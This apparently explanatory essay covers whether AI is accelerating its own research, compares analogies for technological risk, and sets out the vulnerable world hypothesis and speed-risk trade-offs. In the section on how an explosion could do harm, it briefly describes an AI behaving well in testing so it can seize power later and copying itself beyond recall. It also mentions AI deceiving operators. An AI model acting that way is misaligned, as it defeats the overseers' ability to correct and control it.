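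METR's estimate is the strongest evidence of acceleration so far, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and the Associated Press reports that METR's team disagreed about some points.

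AP also reports two reasons the estimate could be too high. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and criticised its small sample and question framing, noting that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

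Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a 1.9-fold gain for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes.

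OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But the chart doesn't show how much more the researchers discover.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

Research can go twice as fast without setting off an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's improvements to AI would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition allows for people doing part of the research. In simplified form, the strength of the loop is

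r × b × 6.5,

and the acceleration sustains itself if this is above 1. The returns to research, r, have the same meaning as before. The boost, b, is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch index. The 6.5 means that algorithms 1% more efficient raise the score by 0.065 points.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, acceleration sustains itself only if the boost is at least 15% per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the boost has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, so they conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

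A loop of that strength could still make progress more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, without ever causing an explosion. Suppose human researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient. Better AI eventually adds another 0.6%, which leads to a further gain of about 0.3%, and so on, with the total approaching 2.4%. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore consistent with the economists' conclusion.

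Different estimates could change that conclusion, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. In their formula, this would raise r to about 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the loop is weaker. Outsiders don't know how much the companies spend on this, so they can't yet tell which correction is larger.

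Cunningham and colleagues also think the boost from each point has been rising, so the loop might soon cross the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration a very loose first draft and said they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Even a loop that crossed the threshold might produce only a growth spurt. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might also rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, until the parts it can't improve account for nearly all of the cost. METR said it saw no significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting this claim. The claim is one of the most important in the report and among the hardest for anyone else to assess.

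### The Riemann hypothesis and the laboratory

AI's most impressive results outside software have been in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

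The computer verification is unusually strong. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, using several independent checkers. They also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, since a correct proof of a different statement would not settle the problem. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

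Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't decided in December whether to award the prize. The article also says that the joint certificate covers the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge claims a more general result too. No human yet fully understands the proof. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

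In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's prize problems. In October, it released 706 more results and warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. The number of announced results is therefore a poor measure of progress until mathematicians have checked them and worked out which ones matter.

Forecasters underestimated how fast this would happen. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave only a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the prize problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These misses are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI can't do some kind of intellectual work.

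AI's results in mathematics are a much weaker reason to expect equally fast progress in medicine. A mathematician can state the whole problem in advance, and an AI can try thousands of approaches without new equipment. The proof checker Lean rejects every invalid step, so failed attempts waste little time and quickly show where the error is. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the result may still be ambiguous. According to Fist and Khan, AI can already design working virus genomes, but someone has to build and test a design to find out whether it works.

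*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more generally that AI can only get good at solving problems if it has a source of them, and that for most problems the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. This claim is too strong if simulations or old data can supply some of those problems. But it explains why skill at mathematics might not carry over to running a hospital or a factory.

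AI research lies between mathematics and biology in how easily ideas can be tested. An engineer can time a faster piece of code in seconds, but may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new model design is better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore stronger evidence about the software loop than about technology in general. The tests that Cunningham and colleagues review show a similar split. AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it often fails at complex debugging.

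### More code, but little extra growth

AI's effects on ordinary output are easiest to look for in software. The Next Web reports that by mid-2026 programmers and their AI agents were submitting 275 million changes a week to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. But the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity far more than software releases. This supports the sceptics, since it suggests that testing, review or a lack of customers prevents much of the extra coding from leading to more releases.

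The evidence from AI companies' revenue is more favourable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Customers are clearly finding AI more useful. But Todd points out that much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and now makes up more of the total. As Anthropic's share increases, the combined growth rate can rise even if no company grows faster than before.

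AI's effect on the rest of the economy is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three. They may not notice gains that employees make quietly, and their forecasts could be as wrong as the mathematicians', but a technology explosion that had already spread through the economy would be hard to miss.

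The supply of AI chips shows no plateau. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing Epoch AI, says the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The total doesn't measure how companies use the chips, which matters because experiments need so many of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

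Rapid growth in chips also makes the other readings harder to interpret, because it could be causing progress that seems to come from the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the size of the economy could eventually constrain this growth. Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, but companies have to build power stations and grid connections where they want the chips.

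### Which observations by 2030 would separate the forecasts?

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by several years. thezvi says a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fist and Khan cite an estimate from a simple METR model that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

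The forecasts disagree far more about consequences. Jones and Tonetti's slower case, in which growth is only 2.5% a year in 2075, could come true even if METR's model is right about 2032, because people might still do essential work outside AI research. Comparing the forecasts therefore requires looking at several indicators separately.

The most informative test would be to see how AI progress changes when chips and staff grow more slowly. If the loop's strength stays near 0.6, halving the growth of these inputs would eventually halve the pace of progress, but if it is above 1, progress would keep accelerating. Power shortages or a fall in investment could slow that growth well before 2030, but outsiders would need to see the results of companies' internal models as well as their public ones.

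A second thing to watch is how well AI does on messy work that no computer can grade. If horizons on such work double as quickly as they do in software, the argument that AI progresses only on checkable tasks will look weak. If in 2030 AI is proving theorems that no human can follow but still can't run a laboratory without constant help, sceptics will have been right about an important bottleneck.

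In medicine, the number of drugs approved by 2030 will be a poor measure of whether AI is speeding up progress, because drugs that AI designs in 2027 may still be in trials. The share of new drugs that succeed in early trials should show an effect sooner. A clear rise in that share would mean that AI was producing better candidates, whereas more candidates with the same failure rate might only mean longer queues for testing.

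World economic growth will probably be the slowest indicator to respond. Growth of 10% in 2030 would be strong evidence for an explosion, but growth of 3% would fit either a plateau or an intelligence explosion that had begun in 2029 and not yet affected the economy outside data centres.

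## Is rapidly advancing technology like a loaded gun?

We could forecast perfectly how fast technology will advance and still not know whether that speed is dangerous. People who think rapid progress is dangerous often compare technology to a loaded gun. In *The Knowledge Explosion*, a post on an online philosophy forum, Jake (2018) asks whether someone who walked around all day with a loaded gun in their mouth would be managing it well just because it hadn't gone off yet. Jake was talking about nuclear weapons, but he expects the same process of discovery to keep producing other powers on that scale.

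The comparison makes three claims:

1. The harm is already latent, and a small act would release it.
2. The holder's judgement lags behind the power held.
3. Nobody can take back the shot.

### Is the gun already loaded?

The first claim is true of a technology if someone could use what already exists to cause a catastrophe quickly and without much help. Nuclear missiles on alert clearly fit, because a president can order a launch within minutes. A freezer containing a dangerous virus comes close, since one careless person could let it out, though the size of the outbreak would depend on how well the virus spreads. Solar panels don't fit. Fossil fuels don't either, even though they are very harmful, because their damage comes from billions of small acts over many decades.

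Not all technology is like a loaded gun. One reader of Jake's post pointed out that learning the next digit of pi doesn't endanger anyone. Another noted that turning a discovery into a weapon usually takes a long time and a lot of money, and that the first atomic bomb cost billions of dollars. Jake replied that mathematics looks harmless by itself but helped to make nuclear weapons possible. That is true, but the standard is too broad, because it would also make learning to count dangerous.

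A more defensible version of the analogy is that technology keeps making it easier to cause a catastrophe. For this to be true, the difficulty of causing a catastrophe would have to fall faster than the difficulty of preventing one. That may be happening with engineered viruses, as the tools for making them get cheaper. It has happened much less with nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium is still difficult to do and to hide after eighty years.

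The historian Melvin Kranzberg took a position between calling technology a weapon and calling it just a tool. His first law is that "technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral" (quoted in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*). Technology always has effects, but whether they are good depends on other things, such as the quality of a society's institutions.

### Does judgement lag behind power?

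Jake observes that adults limit the power they give to children but assume they can handle any amount themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, expressed a similar worry in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* He wrote that "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable" for the explosive power people would have by 1980.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since he wrote that, which is some evidence against him, although it may partly have been luck. Other cases are mixed. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture that bacteria would become resistant if people took too little of it. Farmers later fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, and doctors prescribed the drugs for viral infections, on which they have no effect. But judgement doesn't always lag, since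 governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone, only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The general claim would be true if new dangers arrived faster than societies could build safeguards against them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would happen in a technology explosion.

The image also misleads by giving the gun a single holder. A reader of Jake's post argued that countries know AI research is risky but fund it anyway because they can't count on their rivals to hold back. If so, making every government wiser might change very little, since each would still have a reason to go ahead. More holders also make a shot more likely. If each holder has a 1% chance of firing in any year, one holder has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without firing, but ten holders have only a 37% chance of all doing so.

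### Could people undo the damage?

Jake says that until about the 1950s, people could make a terrible mistake, clean up, learn from it and carry on, as Europe did even after the Second World War. He thinks a large nuclear war would leave nobody able to clean up. When a reader objected that it might not kill everyone, Jake agreed and said he meant the collapse of modern civilisation. That is a big concession, because survivors might eventually rebuild. The third claim is strictly true only of an existential catastrophe, and nobody knows whether nuclear war would be one.

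Most technologies are not like a loaded gun. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the fault. Viruses are an intermediate case. Nobody can call back a virus after it escapes, but quarantine and vaccines can limit deaths. For AI, much depends on who has the system. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of strangers have downloaded, or that has copied itself elsewhere.

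### What do accelerationists answer?

Accelerationists can point out that people design guns to do harm, but design most technology to do something useful. This is a good reply to general distrust of technology, but it is less reassuring about particular inventions, because good intentions don't prevent bad effects. For example, chemists introduced CFCs as safe substitutes for poisonous refrigerants, but CFCs turned out to destroy ozone. If a mistake could be irreversible, one harmful invention would matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

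They can also answer that tools defend people. Vaccines protect against both natural and engineered viruses, and according to an essay in Quillette, the threat of mutual nuclear destruction helped keep the peace after 1945. The nuclear example complicates both sides' arguments. If deterrence worked, the weapons protected people, but only because they stayed ready to use, and deterrence offers no protection against a false alarm. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, correctly judged that the report was false.

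Accelerationists' best answer is that humanity was never safe without modern technology. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, mostly from disease and hunger. The figure is now about 4%. A fairer comparison would be someone who picked up a gun because they were already under attack, rather than someone who was safe until they picked it up.

Participants in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Much?*, a 2012 forum discussion, made a similar argument. One said that people could have issued the same warning at every technological advance, and would have been wrong every time. The writer who had started the discussion replied that earlier tools weren't powerful enough to end civilisation. He was right that surviving clubs and swords is little evidence that we would survive hydrogen bombs. Disease and famine also never came close to killing everyone. The history of medicine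 and farming is therefore a strong argument for more medicine and better farming, but a weaker one for an invention that might cause human extinction.

### The Dark Forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, published in Chinese in 2008, each civilisation is like a hunter with a gun, creeping through a dark forest and shooting anyone he finds. The argument's two axioms are that survival is a civilisation's first need and that civilisations keep expanding although the amount of matter in the universe is fixed. Civilisations can't tell whether distant neighbours are friendly, or what those neighbours think of them. Even a primitive neighbour is a threat, because it might go through a "technological explosion" and overtake the others before they noticed. Every civilisation therefore hides, and destroys any other it discovers.

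Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilds this argument as a game and finds that the two axioms aren't enough. Suppose that two civilisations have found each other, that a strike succeeds with probability q, and that the other side strikes with probability r. A civilisation that waits dies with probability rq. One that strikes first dies with probability (1 − q)q, because a failed strike gives away its position and the target shoots back. If the cost of the weapon is negligible, striking first is safer when

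r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 80% of the time, the threshold is 20%. If 5% of civilisations are hostile, two peaceful ones could leave each other alone, as long as each expected the other to do the same. But if there is also a 20% chance that a peaceful civilisation will become a lethal threat before anyone can check on it, the total threat rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%. This is above the threshold, so striking first becomes the only stable choice. A technological explosion can therefore turn an uneasy peace into a war. However, as Ou acknowledges, this calculation assumes that a civilisation that becomes able to kill also becomes willing to. The case for hiding is much stronger, since it requires only that some civilisations are hostile, that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find, and that extinction would be far worse than missing out on contact.

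Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, also thinks it makes sense to fear a genocidal civilisation, but not to become one. He objects that the forest isn't dark, because space is mostly transparent and advanced civilisations could look for others with large telescopes. If they killed everyone they saw, they would probably have found Earth by now. Telescopes wouldn't give much warning of an attack, though. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship travelling so close to the speed of light that it would arrive 0.15 seconds behind its own signals after a year's flight.

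Our failure to detect aliens is weak evidence for Liu's idea. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that hiding or self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain it, since we might notice other civilisations if even 1% of them did neither. It also finds a substantial probability that we are alone. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, objects to Chinese nationalists treating the theory as self-evidently true of countries. Governments on Earth can talk within seconds, inspect each other's weapons and trade, and each of these weakens the case for striking first. The technological explosion might still apply to countries. If AI could transform a rival's army within months, a year-old inspection would provide little reassurance, which is a good reason to inspect more often.

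### Other images, same three claims

| Image | Is the harm already there? | Does judgement lag? | Is the harm irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn of inventions | Nobody knows | Yes, nobody can see what comes next | Yes, if the ball is black |
| Technological adolescence | Yes | Yes, but it catches up | In a few cases |
| Russian roulette | Yes, in one chamber | Yes, since the player agrees to play | Yes |
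| Lily pond | No, it builds up | Yes, the owner notices late | Perhaps, once the pond is full |
| Car with brakes | Only at high speed | No | Only after a bad crash |
| Fire or the printing press | To some extent | At first | No |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, for helpful or mixed inventions, but a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His vulnerable world hypothesis starts from this comparison. A reader of *Our relationship with knowledge*, another essay against the idea that more knowledge is always better, complained that it only repeated Bostrom. But the loaded gun differs from the urn because the gun is already dangerous, while the urn may contain no black ball. Bostrom's comparison assumes that there is one and that people can't recognise it before they draw it. Researchers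 have some foresight and can choose what to study, but before physicists understood the atom, nobody could have guessed that pushing two lumps of metal together fast enough, each light enough to carry, would destroy a city.

The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as going through a *technological adolescence*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in a 2026 essay about AI. The comparison is more hopeful than the loaded gun because adolescents usually grow up, but it relies on the assumption that maturity comes with time. Teenagers also have adults to guide them, and we know from billions of earlier cases that most survive, whereas humanity has no older civilisation to consult and no record of how often others survive. If wisdom comes mainly from handling power, waiting might not produce much of it.

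In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, the same as one turn of Russian roulette. If the risk stayed at that level each century, humanity would have a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Much?* says that the loaded chamber must come up sooner or later, and cites Stephen Hawking's view that small yearly risks add up to near certainty. Catastrophe is nearly certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If it started at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving forever.

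Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) applies the loaded-gun image to AI, arguing that a superintelligence can't be controlled. Even if so, an uncontrolled AI wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, so the comparison also needs an estimate of how likely losing control is to end in disaster.

*The Limits to Growth* retells a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The pond is only 3% covered on day 25 and half covered on day 29. The riddle assumes growth continues at full speed up to a fixed limit, but real lilies slow down as they run out of space. An owner who knew the doubling time could also act on day 20. As with the delays in World3, the warning matters most when growth is fast, because the owner has little time to act after the halfway point.

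People now argue that safety work helps technology to advance, just as brakes let people drive faster than they safely could without them. Venkatesh Rao similarly argues for slowing down in order to go fast. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the same comparison in 1942 to defend business practices that restrict competition. The comparison assumes that the brakes already work at the speed the car is going. Regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, but nobody has yet shown that regulators could stop an intelligence explosion, or that every competing company would slow down at the same time.

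People who favour speed often compare new technologies to fire or the printing press. In the discussion of Jake's post, another participant linked to an academic project that treated attacks on Gutenberg's press as early resistance to innovation. Jake replied that the people clinging to the past are those who still assume that more knowledge is always better. His reply doesn't show why the comparison fails. The comparison assumes that failures will stay small enough for people to recover and learn from them. Fires destroyed whole cities, and survivors rebuilt them with wider streets and brick walls. Fire is a good comparison if people can recover from the worst AI accidents in the same way, but not if those accidents end civilisation.

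### What are people really disagreeing about?

Analogies like the loaded gun can make a disagreement about technology look like a difference in temperament. To find the claims behind such disagreements, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments about AI's risks from nearly eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models worked independently on each step, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: a current or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

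The interviews contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers compared these in pairs to find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled something else. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so people cited them often but disagreed about them comparatively rarely.

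One pair turned on a clash of analogies. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun compares AI to the turbojet. Engineers didn't start with a general theory of jet safety, but improved their designs over decades until the engines were reliable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three questions:

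- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can well-behaved AI systems stop the ones that go wrong, so that people can recover?
- Does the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures apply when there is no second chance?

The first question is close to whether judgement lags behind power, and the other two are about whether the harm can be undone. The models classified the clash between the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine as a consequence of the first question. That seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve gradually and still think that one uncorrected bug would eventually be fatal. The clash depends at least as much on whether people can recover from failures. Engineers could perfect the turbojet because a crash killed the people on one aircraft and everyone else could still fix the design.

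The study also compares Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI. Andreessen complains that arguments for existential risk yield no testable predictions. Yudkowsky says the critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators or get past their security. Researchers could settle some of this dispute before that point by testing whether models deceive people and how well safeguards contain them, although the most direct test would also be the most dangerous if Yudkowsky is right.

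These results come from the guests of one podcast, who may not argue the way other people do. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 out of 200 without reservation, but that check didn't cover how the models separated root disagreements from their consequences. Koçak and colleagues cite some independent support from an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes instead of morals. The experts barely moved closer together during that time.

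## Does faster progress raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

A technology explosion could end in catastrophe even if no single invention would cause one on its own, because people would have to deal with many dangerous inventions at about the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these problems *grand challenges*. A serious counterargument is that progress eventually makes people safer, so going slowly would only prolong the danger.

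### How could an explosion do harm?

New weapons are the most obvious danger. Biologists could design viruses that spread faster than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. Drones the size of a beetle could carry poison or explosives, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Even a defensive invention could start a war. If a nuclear power were about to complete a working missile shield, its rivals would have a reason to strike before it could attack them without fear of retaliation.

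Leaders would also have less time to think. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Whoever led a technology explosion might be able to seize power. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but robots that always obeyed would remove that check. AI systems might also take control themselves. One might behave well in testing so that it could gain power later, and by the time anyone noticed, it might have made copies of itself that no one could recall.

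Speed causes only some of this danger, such as the danger of rushed decisions. An engineered virus would be just as deadly if it had taken 50 years to develop instead of five, although governments would have had longer to prepare.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a new technology made mass destruction easy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Fortunately, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If one person in ten million wanted to blow up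 a city, that would be about 800 people today.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
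- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By "devastation" Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is terrible but far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were certain to survive. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

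| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
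| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Close surveillance might stop a lone bomber, but it wouldn't stop two governments from attacking if each feared a first strike by the other, so these two dangers need different remedies.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The hypothesis doesn't determine how fast technology should advance. Slower progress would postpone a devastating invention, but the delay would help only if people used it to prepare defences or change one of the three features.

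The most controversial part is Bostrom's remedy for Type 1. He thinks only real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, would give general protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that this throws a "wet blanket" over political liberty as well as technological progress. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The liberty objection shows that the remedy would do harm, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Hanson's doubt is more relevant to whether the hypothesis is true.

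A surveillance state built to catch people who want to destroy civilisation might also produce more of them. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism creates many such people. That is plausible, but his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father.

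### Could researchers map the dangers in advance?

Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's image of inventors drawing balls blindly from an urn. Technologies build on each other, so he thinks researchers could map them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. A rough map could be enough, just as a good mechanic can find a fault in a car by knowing roughly how its parts fit together, without knowing every part. Researchers could build such a map by combining expert surveys, patent data and simulations.

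He expects critics to say that technology is too complicated to map. He replies that the burden of proof is on them, because people have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. That seems hasty, since people also fail at many things they thought were possible. A better reply is that even a partial map would be useful. For example, biologists already know that the human immune system would have little defence against "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, though nobody has made such bacteria yet.

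A more serious problem is that a map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Every entry would raise the same dilemma Szilard faced about whether to warn other physicists.

### Why can speed cut either way?

A *state risk* accumulates as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear missiles on alert. A *transition risk* comes from taking a particular step, such as building the first superintelligent AI. Faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to state risks, but it may make the steps more dangerous.

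Suppose the world faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, and that the danger will end once technology has advanced by a certain amount. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. If it takes 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. But if faster progress doubles the yearly risk to 0.4%, the total over 50 years is back to 18%. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, faster progress makes catastrophe more likely.

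Now add a transition risk. Suppose that at today's speed new technologies contribute another 0.1% a year. If each new technology is equally dangerous however fast it arrives, doubling the speed doubles this yearly risk, because twice as many arrive each year. If each one also becomes twice as dangerous when people develop it twice as fast, the yearly risk quadruples. The two assumptions lead to very different totals:

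| Speed compared with today | Years of danger | Total risk if haste doesn't make each technology more dangerous | Total risk if haste makes each one proportionally more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 39% | 36% |
| Same | 100 | 26% | 26% |
| Twice | 50 | 18% | 26% |
| Four times | 25 | 14% | 36% |
| Ten times | 10 | 11% | 64% |

The last row corresponds to a century of progress in a decade. It is either the safest row or by far the most dangerous one, depending on an assumption that nobody has measured. (In the last column, the safest speed is about 1.4 times today's.)

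Competition is one reason haste might make a step more dangerous. Bostrom imagines that the physicists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out whether the danger was real. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

The essay *AI acceleration* argues that if safe AI requires ten steps, taking them in 5 years instead of 20 would mean less time exposed to danger. This is right about state risk, which builds up over time. But if each step carries its own risk, people still have to take all ten and would have less time to learn from each one before taking the next.

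McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tries to quantify the same trade-off. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on controlling AI lowers this by about one percentage point. He also assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence could end all other existential risks. Under these assumptions, waiting another year lowers the total risk if those other risks add up to less than about 1% a year.

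Ord's estimates favor waiting. He puts the risk of catastrophe over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves less than 0.1% a year for everything else. The assumed reduction in AI risk from a year of research is more than ten times as large. But that reduction is a guess, and a pause might not deliver it. Researchers learn more from systems that resemble the final one, so a year spent working on older AI might achieve less. Companies could also stockpile chips during a pause, and AI might then advance more suddenly when it ended.

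### Does getting richer make people safer?

So far, the examples have simply assumed that the danger will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason why it might: as people get richer, they become willing to give up more of their income for safety. In their main model,

consumption = A × x, and yearly risk = d × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the fraction of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying to detect new diseases. The constant d sets the scale of the risk. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the yearly risk, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

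In the model, people who are still fairly poor value extra consumption too highly to give any up for safety, so risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect. A government that weighs the two sensibly then gives up a growing share of consumption, and risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

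Their simulation puts today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years at a little under 0.2%, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, because a growing share of resources goes to safety.

The result depends mainly on three assumptions:

- **Safety spending can keep up with technology (β > α).** Otherwise catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero.
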